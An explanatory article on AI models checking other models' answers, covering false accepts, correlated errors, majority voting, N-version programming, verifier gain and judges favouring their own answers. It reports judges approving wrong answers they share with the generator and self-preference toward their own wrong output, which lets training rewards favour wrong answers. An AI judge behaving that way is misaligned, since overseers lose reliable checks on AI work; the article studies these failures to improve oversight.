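# Using one AI model to check another: independent judges, panels of different models, and narrow yes/no questions

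## What an AI checker does, and why its mistakes must differ from the author's

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. The reply may be a summary of a contract, a diagnosis, a proof or another computer program, and someone has to check whether it is right. Human checking is slow and expensive, so people often have a second language model check the answer, or have the same model check its own answer under a fresh instruction. The model that writes the answer is the *generator*, and the model that accepts, rejects or scores it is the *verifier*. Researchers usually call the verifier a *judge* when its job is to evaluate answers.

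Using one AI model to judge another's answers became known as LLM-as-a-judge in 2023 (LLM stands for large language model). In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then a leading model from OpenAI, which of two chatbot answers was better, and compared its choices with people's. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. This made it a cheap substitute for surveying people's preferences. Whether a model can tell a true answer from a false one is a harder question, and much of the later use of AI judges depends on it.

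A judge's verdict can serve as a filter, so that users see only the answers that pass. It can also be used for best-of-N selection, in which the generator writes several candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest score. It can measure quality, with the share of answers that pass serving as the generator's test score. In training, it can supply the reward, which shifts the generator's parameters towards whatever the judge scores highly.

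*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to calculate rewards for open-ended questions. Each question comes with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The judge marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total of the positive weights. An answer that meets criteria worth 5 and 3 points and misses one worth 2 earns 0.8. This kind of training used to rely on deterministic checks, such as running the code or comparing a number with the known solution. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), it is now moving to judges with weighted rubrics in fields where no such check exists. Running the code exposes a bug even if another model would have made the same one, but a judge might miss it.

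### Two kinds of mistake

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a wrong answer (a *false accept*) or reject a correct one (a *false reject*). *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it is the number that matters to someone who sees only the accepted answers.

If a generator is right 80% of the time and a verifier passes 90% of the right answers, the verifier's usefulness depends on how many wrong answers it also passes. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers under two assumptions about that number.

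| Out of 1,000 answers | Verifier passes 20% of wrong answers | Verifier passes 70% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 720 | 720 |
| Right, rejected (false rejects) | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong, accepted (false accepts) | 40 | 140 |
| Wrong, rejected | 160 | 60 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 83.7% |

The left-hand verifier removes most of the errors. The right-hand verifier tends to accept the same wrong answers that the generator produces, so it raises accuracy by less than four points. Most of its rejections are also mistaken, since 80 of the 140 answers it rejects are correct.

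The same calculation is simpler in odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. An acceptance multiplies those odds by the verifier's pass rate for right answers divided by its pass rate for wrong ones. If those rates are 90% and 20%, the factor is 4.5 and the odds become 18 to 1. If they are 90% and 70%, the factor is about 1.3 and the odds rise to just over 5 to 1. If the two rates are equal, an acceptance leaves the odds unchanged, however strict or lenient the verifier is.

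Verifier errors also distort measurements of the generator's accuracy. Using the share of answers passed as the estimate would give 76% with the first verifier and 86% with the second, when the true figure is 80%. If the second verifier were used as a training reward, it would reward seven in ten wrong answers.

The same verifier could have produced both the 20% and the 70%, because a false-accept rate depends on the verifier, the model that generated the answers, and the questions. A verifier that catches most errors from one generator may accept those of another. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models that are strong solvers accept wrong answers more often when the answers come from themselves or their own model family.

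### Why agreement does not measure independence

Counting how often two models agree is a poor way to tell whether they reason in similar ways. Two competent models agree most of the time because both are usually right.

A designer wants the two models' errors to have *independence given the truth*. This means that when an answer is wrong, one model accepting it doesn't change the chance that the other will too. If the models share misconceptions, one model's mistake makes the same mistake by the other more likely. Independence given the truth doesn't require the models to disagree about correct answers.

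*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) shows why the rate at which two models agree is a poor measure of how many errors they share. On yes/no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. Two models that are each right half the time would agree on only 50% by chance. If they also agree on 82%, they share many more errors than chance would produce. A correction called error consistency distinguishes the two pairs. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance, then divides by the most agreement possible beyond chance, which gives 0 for the first pair and 0.64 for the second. The paper refines this measure so that it uses the models' stated probabilities and no longer counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

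*Error correlation*, then, is the degree to which two models err on the same items, beyond what their error rates alone would produce. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write down what it costs. Let two models judge the same false claims, with error rates p₁ and p₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept a false claim is

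p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% on false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 0.5% of those claims. If the worse model also makes every error the better one makes, both are wrong on 5%, ten times as many, even though each model's accuracy is unchanged. A moderate correlation of 0.3 gives about 2.5%.

The formula also shows that a less correlated checker can be worse if it makes too many mistakes. Suppose a checker with a 20% error rate and a correlation of only 0.1 replaces the one with a 5% error rate. Shared errors rise from 2.5% to 3.2%, because the weaker checker makes so many mistakes that some coincide with the generator's by chance.

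Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairs from different model families made less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% against 9.8%, and with a second type of classifier it was slightly higher. The models judged fixed claims that neither had written. The correlation may well be higher when one model judges another's writing.

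*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap differently, by checking how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. With three wrong options, random picking would give 33%. Across pairs drawn from 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was about 60%. The 33% baseline makes the finding look somewhat stronger than it is, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and would draw any reader. These shared errors still matter for a verifier, because it has to catch tempting wrong answers.

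Kim and colleagues also found that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same company or share a base architecture. More accurate models also make more similar errors, even after allowing for company and architecture, so using two of the best models may not fix the problem. When they used one model's answers to grade the other models, the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge.

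Goel and colleagues found the same bias in judges that graded free-text answers without an official solution. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, a model from another company. But the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to get higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. These models date from 2024, and the size of the effect may have changed since.

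### What a majority vote assumes

Because one verifier may share the generator's blind spots, we might ask several and take a vote. The argument for voting dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved what is now called the Condorcet jury theorem. The theorem concerns a group that decides by majority between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, greater than one half, and that whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

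If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such judges, this rises to 94.2%, and with nine, to 98.0%. If all nine always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, so paying for eight extra judges doesn't improve accuracy.

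The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why the second assumption rarely holds. Even if voters use secret ballots and never talk to each other, their votes can be correlated because the same misleading witness, textbook or noisy room influences all of them. For language models, the likely common causes include overlapping training text and the question itself, which may confuse any model that reads it.

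We can restore independence by sorting the cases into easy and confusing ones and treating the votes as independent within each group. But the first assumption, that each voter is right more than half the time, may then fail on the confusing cases. Suppose judges are right on 95% of easy cases and 35% of confusing ones, and a quarter of the cases are confusing. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall. A majority vote of three judges is right 81.5% of the time, but with five the figure is 80.8%, and with nine it is 79.3%, which is worse than one judge alone. As the panel grows, the figure falls towards 75%, because the majority becomes more reliably right on the easy cases and more reliably wrong on the confusing ones.

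Real panels can fall far short of independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models and estimated that together they provided about as much information as two independent votes.

### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Some engineers also proposed testing software by running two versions on many inputs and treating the output as correct wherever they agree. Both methods work only if the versions fail on different inputs.

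The most thorough test of that assumption appeared in a journal in 1986. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, reported on 27 programs written from one specification by students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the work. Each program performed a small part of an anti-missile system's job, deciding from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Each had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because using the same set for all of them could have removed the same faults from every program. All 27 then ran on one million random inputs, and a carefully checked reference program supplied the correct outputs.

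Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, about 127 inputs would have caused multiple failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

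The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically sound but fails in borderline cases on a machine with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the angle at the chosen point either zero or 180 degrees. The programmers had not copied one another, and the shared faults that the two researchers had examined involved programs from both universities.

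Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, objected that the students had worked without a proper development method and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that a NASA group had since collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured, and had reached the same conclusion. Knight and Leveson added that two programs can fail on the same input because it is difficult, even if their faults look unrelated in the code, and this also applies to language models. Comparing how two versions are written is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will fail together.

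They claimed the result for only one problem. They concluded that the usual calculations overstate the benefit of voting, not that voting is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used the original specification with five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the screening. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common fault was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

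Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three, and Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence for the method. These averages exaggerate the benefit, though, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of all the individual failures, and any two sound partners will outvote it. Without that program, the single-program average would be about 173. Voting removed the uncommon mistakes but not the common one. In the 32% of trios that failed at all, the average was about 416 failures and the maximum 419, so nearly all of them seem to have failed on the same inputs.

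### Who checks, what the checker sees, and what it is asked

Both experiments changed the authors but kept the specification and the task the same. A designer who wants a verifier to fail differently from the generator can change more than the author.

The most common remedy is to change who does the checking. Asking the same judge again is the weakest form of this. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) notes that repeated votes average out a judge's random errors but not the errors it makes every time. Using different models helps more, though only partly. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and simulated majority votes among them. Groups of five raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which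 is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. For groups built from a single model, the figure was below 30%.

The second choice is *what the checker sees*. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 approved wrong answers to elementary mathematics problems that it could solve when asked separately. On ten such problems, each judged with the two answers in both orders, it failed 14 times out of 20. When it was also given a reference solution, it failed 3 times out of 20. The experiment was small and used one old model, but it shows that a checker can adopt the author's error by reading it, even when the two models share no misconception.

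A designer can also change what the checker is asked. In the same test, prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step before grading, without a reference solution, reduced its failures from 14 to 6. Other options are to ask for a yes or no instead of a score, or to ask about one criterion at a time instead of the whole list. These changes don't always have the expected effect. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on rewards from two kinds of judge, one that answered true or false and one that gave 0 to 10 points. The points led to better results in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the judges that gave them were not consistently more accurate. Accuracy was measured as agreement with the majority verdict of three stronger models, so a mistake shared by most of those three would have counted as correct.

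## Thirty-seven models checking their own and one another's answers

A fair test of changing the checker needs many models both answering questions and checking answers, because a checker that catches one model's mistakes may miss another's. *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, by Jack Lu, Ryan Teehan and two colleagues at New York University, reports such a test. Each model answered questions from nine benchmarks, or standard question sets, then judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

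The abstract and the full list in the appendix both give 37 models. Of these, 21 are post-trained, meaning their developers trained them further to follow instructions or to reason, and 16 are base models, which have learned only to continue text. The methods section mentions only 12 base models, leaving out four from Meta's Llama series. Most of the main results come from the 21 post-trained models, and two experiments use only 12 of those, the three smallest from each family.

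The post-trained models fall into four families: Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Alibaba made both Qwen families, and the DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its own reasoning model, R1. Many of the "cross-family" pairs are therefore related, so the study probably understates how useful an unrelated checker is.

Lu and colleagues generated three of the benchmarks themselves: Sudoku grids with 12 blank cells, multiplications of small matrices, and 3SAT logic puzzles, which ask for true/false values that make a formula true. The other six cover school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME), common sense (CSQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and two groups of subjects from MMLU, a large exam-style test. A program can check the answer to every question, so the researchers could mark each verdict right or wrong.

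The verifier did not see the official answer. Its prompt described it as a teacher marking a student's work and instructed it to reason step by step and finish with "correct" or "incorrect". A model checking its own answer therefore worked in a fresh conversation, and the prompt did not identify the answer as its own.

### Verifier gain

Suppose the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. Let *a* be the generator's accuracy, *t* the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A single attempt produces a right answer that passes with probability *at*, and a wrong answer that passes with probability (1 − *a*)*f*. If the verifier rejects the attempt, the generator tries again with the same odds. Whichever attempt finally passes, the chance that it is right is

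*at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

This is the verifier's precision. *Verifier gain* is precision minus *a*, the generator's accuracy without any checking. In the earlier example, where the generator is right 80% of the time, the verifier that passed 20% of wrong answers has a gain of 14.7 percentage points, and the one that passed 70% has a gain of 3.7.

The gain from verification cannot exceed the generator's error rate. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones raises accuracy among accepted answers by 33 percentage points if the generator is right 20% of the time, but by less than 4 points if it is right 95% of the time.

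Resampling approaches the predicted gain faster when the verifier accepts more attempts. With the weaker of those two generators, the verifier accepts only 34% of attempts. At that rate, 29% of questions would still have no accepted answer after three attempts, and fewer than 2% after ten.

The derivation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some questions are much harder than others. Suppose a generator is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. The same verifier then has a precision of 82%, so the predicted gain is 32 points. Resampling would add nothing, because every new answer to a question the generator gets wrong would also be wrong. Precision would still give the share of correct answers users see if the system withheld rejected answers instead of resampling. In that case, 82% of the answers they saw would be correct, and they would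 get no answer to 45% of their questions.

Lu and colleagues tested the prediction by running real resampling with all 144 pairings of 12 models, allowing up to ten attempts and keeping the last one if none passed. Predicted and actual gains correlated, considerably more strongly with ten attempts than with three. Verifier gain can therefore rank pairs of models well, but the predicted gain may not be the right size, and the researchers treat it as a limit on what resampling can achieve. It is also practical, since estimating it takes only one round of checking on questions with known answers.

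Verifier accuracy, the more obvious measure, can be very misleading. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate but has a gain of zero.

### Checking oneself, a relative or a stranger

Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked those of another model in the same family, and largest when they checked those of a model from a different family. Models that were better at solving the problems also verified answers more accurately overall, but they gained no more from checking their own answers than weaker models did.

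The higher rate of false accepts among strong solvers, mentioned earlier, helps to explain this. It appeared only when they checked their own answers or those from their own model family. With answers from other families, better solvers made slightly fewer false accepts. Larger models also rejected fewer correct answers, which raises a verifier's accuracy without making it better at catching errors.

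Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models gain little from self-checking because they already check themselves while solving. They found phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5, the two families that did benefit somewhat from self-checking. A model that has already checked its work once is likely to miss the remaining mistakes when it checks again.

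This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, and with only four families, many other differences could produce the same pattern. A comparison of Qwen models before and after post-training is more informative because it compares models within the same family. Post-training improved Qwen3's problem-solving accuracy by 35.4% on average and Qwen2.5's by 8.2%. In both families, it also raised false accepts in self-checking and reduced the gain from self-checking, but made the models more useful for checking other families' answers.

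The gains from verification also depended on the type of task. They were largest on Sudoku, 3SAT and the two mathematics benchmarks in all three settings. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than solving the puzzle, since the verifier only has to look for repeated digits. To check an answer about a historical fact or a chemical property, the verifier has to know the correct answer, and if it learned the same falsehood as the generator, it will approve the error. Lu and colleagues found smaller gains on benchmarks with questions of this kind. They also warn that the AIME results were unusual, possibly because some models had been trained on similar problems.

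### Strong generators make mistakes that are harder to catch

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how the generator affects verification. They used 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, as both generators and verifiers on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. A strong generator tends to fail only on hard questions, which could make its errors look harder to catch than they are. To avoid this, the researchers measured error detection only on questions that every generator had got wrong at least once.

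The differences were still large. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. That gap may partly reflect the fact that Qwen3-32B is related to the verifier. But nearly every verifier, in all three subjects, rejected fewer of the wrong answers that came from stronger models. The generator's strength had much less effect on right answers, most of which the verifiers accepted regardless of which model wrote them.

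Zhou and colleagues looked at individual examples for an explanation. The weak models' wrong solutions often contained contradictions that the verifier could notice. A strong model might overlook one case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution read well throughout.

The next table shows the verifier gain calculated from the two rejection rates. The generators' accuracies are invented for illustration, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers in every case.

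| Generator | Accuracy alone | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after checking | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 32% | 65% | 25 |
| Strong, with errors as easy to catch | 80% | 32% | 92% | 12 |
| Strong, with errors harder to catch | 80% | 83% | 81% | 1 |

The gain falls from 25 points to 12 because the strong generator makes fewer mistakes, and from 12 to 1 because the verifier misses most of the mistakes that remain.

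Using a better checker didn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B as checkers of three generators, and the gap between the two checkers narrowed as the generator got stronger. With the strongest generator, Qwen2.5-72B, gains peaked at only about 10 points. On reasoning in ordinary language, both checkers accepted more than half of that generator's wrong answers, and GPT-4o accepted more of them than Qwen2.5-7B did.

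Weaker generators gained more from having their answers checked. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points.

These results weaken the case for cross-family checking in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. When Qwen3-32B checks itself, it is checking one of the strongest generators in the study, but its average for other families includes Llama models with as few as a billion parameters, which make more mistakes and more obvious ones. This difference in generators must account for some of the extra gain. It could also explain why false accepts rise with a verifier's solving ability only when it checks its own answers or those of its family. A stronger model that checks itself is also checking a stronger generator, while the outside generators stay much the same from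 one verifier to the next.

Some evidence suggests that similarity matters apart from generator strength. Lu and colleagues converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its content, and used the lists to measure how alike two models' solutions were. Across 108 cross-family pairs, more similar solutions were associated with more false accepts and smaller gains. Generator strength could still explain this pattern, but the researchers repeated the analysis with a second measure: the probability each verifier assigned to a generator's text, minus that generator's average across all verifiers. The subtraction removes most of the differences between generators, and the cross-family pattern remained, though differences among the verifiers may explain part of it. Within families, the gain barely changed with similarity.

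### Accurate models converge on the same wrong answers

Figures from Kim and colleagues suggest that choosing a checker from another company reduces the problem of similarity less than a designer might hope. The 60% overlap in wrong answers described in the previous section came from one leaderboard, Helm. A second leaderboard, run by the AI company Hugging Face, covers 349 models and mostly offers ten options per question. The overlap there was 42%, against 13% by chance, and every pair of models exceeded the chance rate.

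The researchers then estimated how strongly each characteristic of a pair was associated with this overlap. On Helm, coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points. Compared with two models of average accuracy, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate had about 13.5 points more overlap. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added only 5 points, while a shared company added about 7 and a shared base architecture about 8.

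Company names also don't always show which models are related. On Helm, a Google model called text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions. They gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those questions, so comparing their answers would have exposed almost none of these errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

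Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the overlap, because there are only a few wrong answers to choose from. The researchers therefore also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human rating correlated at about 0.65. This figure is probably also too high, because both deviations are measured from the same human rating. If that rating is off, the two models appear to share an error.

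The consequences for measurement follow from simple bookkeeping. In the judging experiment by Kim and colleagues, the judge's own answers served as the answer key. A model loses credit when it is right and the judge is wrong, and it gains undeserved credit when both make the same mistake. The error in its score is therefore

(share of questions on which both give the same wrong answer) − (share on which the model is right and the judge is wrong).

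Suppose a judge that grades answers against its own is right 80% of the time. A weaker model is right 60% of the time. On 5% of all questions the model is right and the judge is wrong, and on 15% both are wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the model gains 9 points for wrong answers the judge accepts and loses 5 for correct answers it rejects, so it scores 64%. If they matched on only a third of those questions, the gains and losses would cancel out. A stronger model is right 90% of the time, including on 12% of all questions where the judge is wrong, and both are wrong on 8%. At the same 60% match rate, it gains about 5 points and loses 12, so it scores about 83%. The true gap between the two models is 30 points, but the gap between their scores is only 19.

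Kim and colleagues found both distortions in practice. They recommend calibrating the error rate for each judge-model pair on questions with known answers. Their judge never read the answers it was marking, which isolates the effect of shared mistakes. A judge that reads the reasoning might spot a flaw, or the reasoning might lead it into an error it wouldn't have made alone.

The judges in the study by Goel and colleagues did read the answers, but they still showed the bias towards similar models described earlier. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and its score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the most capable judges, had the lowest correlation. The control was imperfect because the accuracy figures came from multiple-choice versions of the questions, while the judges graded free text. A model that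 resembled the judge might have written better answers than its multiple-choice score implied.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found, like Kim and colleagues, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They counted only pairs from different developers, so that models trained from one another would not distort the result. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions explained little of it. Neither study establishes why more capable models make more similar mistakes.

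### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. The simplest way to measure it is to show a judge its own answer beside another model's, without names, and count how often it chooses its own. But a model that writes better answers should win more of these comparisons, so a high count alone doesn't prove self-preference.

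*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by using mathematics, knowledge and programming questions with checkable answers. Each of eleven judges compared its own answers with those of seven other models. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so each saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. When exactly one answer was correct, the researchers classed a judge's preference for its own answer as legitimate if that answer was right and harmful if it was wrong.

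Most of the judges' preference for their own answers was legitimate. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55% of comparisons. When only one answer was correct and it chose its own, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was correct, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Among the eleven judges, those better at mathematics and general knowledge tended to show more of this harmful preference when they were wrong.

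The 86% figure is less reliable than it looks. It is an unweighted average over seven opponents, with scores of 100% against five of them and 53% against GPT-4o. A model as good as Qwen2.5-72B seldom gets a problem wrong that a very small model gets right, so some of the 100% scores must be based on only a few cases.

A deeper objection is that a judge that got a question wrong will probably misjudge anyone's answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, leaving the better answer beside it unchanged. If the judge favours the substitute just as strongly, its preference doesn't depend on who wrote the answer. Self-preference is only the amount by which the judge favours its own answer more than the substitute.

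They applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, including that of Chen and colleagues, across a total of 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the self-preference that the older methods measured remained after applying it. GPT-4 showed the reverse of self-preference when it judged news summaries. On one dataset, it gave its own inferior summaries a 47% chance of winning and other models' inferior summaries about 70%.

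The average is low, but among the larger Qwen2.5 models, the extra preference for their own wrong answers rose worryingly with size. On MMLU, it was 3 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter model, then 10, 13, 17 and, for the 72-billion-parameter model, 19 points. The largest model's average probability of voting for a wrong answer was 62% if it had written the answer itself and about 43% if another model had. This last comparison rests on only 50 questions, but the steady rise across five sizes is unlikely to be due to chance.

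For anyone choosing a verifier, the 43% matters more than the extra 19 points, because the judge backed a wrong answer over a correct one that often even when it had written neither. A different checker helps mainly by solving questions that the generator can't, so it adds little if it fails on the same ones.

Researchers need another standard for judging work that has no official answer, such as summaries. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used a majority vote of three judges from other model families and checked 283 of the verdicts by hand. Such a vote removes the judge's bias toward its own work, but any preference or blind spot that the three judges share becomes part of the standard.

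The same study tried reminding a judge, Llama-3.1-8B, of its bias. The reminder corrected none of the biased votes and overturned most of the sound ones. The researchers also used steering vectors to alter the model's internal activity. Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the biased votes, but they also reversed between 47% and 93% of the votes in which the judge had rightly preferred its own summary. This was a small test, with one judge and one task, but it suggests that the judge had no separate way to tell when its preference was deserved.

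### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen and colleagues found that judges did better when they reasoned before deciding. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-14B chose its own wrong answer over a correct one 60% of the time when it gave an immediate verdict and 27% of the time when it reasoned first. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 71% and 56%. For judges of the same two sizes trained to reason at length, the rates were lower still, at 24% and 35%. Reasoning helped less on MMLU, where a judge often either knows the fact or doesn't. The researchers didn't run this test on Qwen2.5-72B, the model with the 86% figure.

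The comparison with long-reasoning judges isn't fully controlled. Those judges were different models, trained by DeepSeek, and they judged their own answers, so both the judge and the set of mistakes differed.

With the control for other models' wrong answers, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning first had mixed effects on extra self-preference. For Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, it fell from 23 points to 10. On the mathematics problems, it rose from 9 points to 19 for Qwen2.5-7B and from none to 18 points for Qwen2.5-14B. The two Qwen models' figures without reasoning are each based on fewer than 30 questions, so the increases may be partly noise.

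The two studies measure different things, and a designer may care more about the first. If reasoning helps a judge solve the problem, the judge will vote for fewer wrong answers, both its own and other models'. That makes it a better verifier, even if any bias towards its own writing stays the same.

### How much a different model helps

Using a checker from another model family is worthwhile, especially when the generator is a strong reasoning model that would otherwise check itself, but it makes the check only modestly more independent. Kim and colleagues found that the overlap in wrong answers is 50% or more when two models share a company or an architecture. It falls by only 2 to 14 points when they don't, and remains far above chance. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana likewise found only a small difference between same-family and different-family pairs.

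Such a reduction improves accuracy less when the generator is strong. Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time, and a verifier from its own family passes 90% of its right answers and 83% of its wrong ones. If a verifier from another family also passes 90% of the right answers but only 70% of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 81.3% to 83.7%.

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 are far stronger. If the trends have continued, the newer models' mistakes will be harder for other models to catch, and more of those mistakes will be shared. This is unconfirmed because none of the studies includes a current model. Checkers may also have improved faster than generators, particularly on tasks like Sudoku, where checking an answer is easier than producing one.

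The safest course is to measure how often a verifier accepts wrong answers from the actual generator, rather than rely on the verifier's general accuracy or model family. This too gets harder as generators improve. If a generator is right 95% of the time, a sample of 1,000 answers with known solutions contains only about 50 mistakes. A verifier that accepted 35 of them would have an estimated false-accept rate of 70%, plus or minus about 13 points. That margin is as wide as the improvement in the example above, so telling the two verifiers apart would take several thousand answers.

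## Judges with and without the official answer

A verifier's mistakes depend on what it reads as well as which model it is. A designer with only one model can give the verifier information that the generator lacked, such as an official answer, or hide the generator's draft from it. A verifier that has the official answer only has to compare two answers, so it may catch a mistake that it would have made itself.

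Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, measured how much judges depend on that information, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwan's national examinations. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, each ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies. Each of these six configurations answered the questions, then graded every configuration's answers three times. The full rubric contained the official answer, where the examining board had published one, and usually a list of criteria with points for each level of achievement.

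With the full rubric, the choice of judge hardly affected the marks. Higher effort raised the marks for Luna's answers from 79% to 93%, but when judges used it, their average mark changed by less than one percentage point. Differences between judges accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in marks. Lin also had two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, grade the same answers, and their marks were as close to the consensus as the cheaper judges' marks.

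Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and had the six original judges grade the answers again. Reliability in the table is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the judges.

| What the judge saw besides the question and the answer | Reliability | Change in average mark |
|---|---|---|
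| Full rubric | 0.880 | – |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +1.6 points |
| Nothing | 0.628 | +7.4 points |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference, but removing the official answer made the judges more lenient and less consistent. Their marks also moved away from the consensus they had reached with the full rubric. Without the official answer, Luna's marks differed from that consensus by an average of 14.3 points at low effort and 11.4 points at high effort. Extra effort reduced the difference by about a fifth, and it helped about twice as much as it did when the judges had the official answer.

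The effect depended on whether a judge could work out the answer for itself. On a mathematics question and one of the civics questions, the judges still separated better answers from worse ones. On questions where they needed the official answer to check a response, the gaps between their marks shrank to about a third of their former size.

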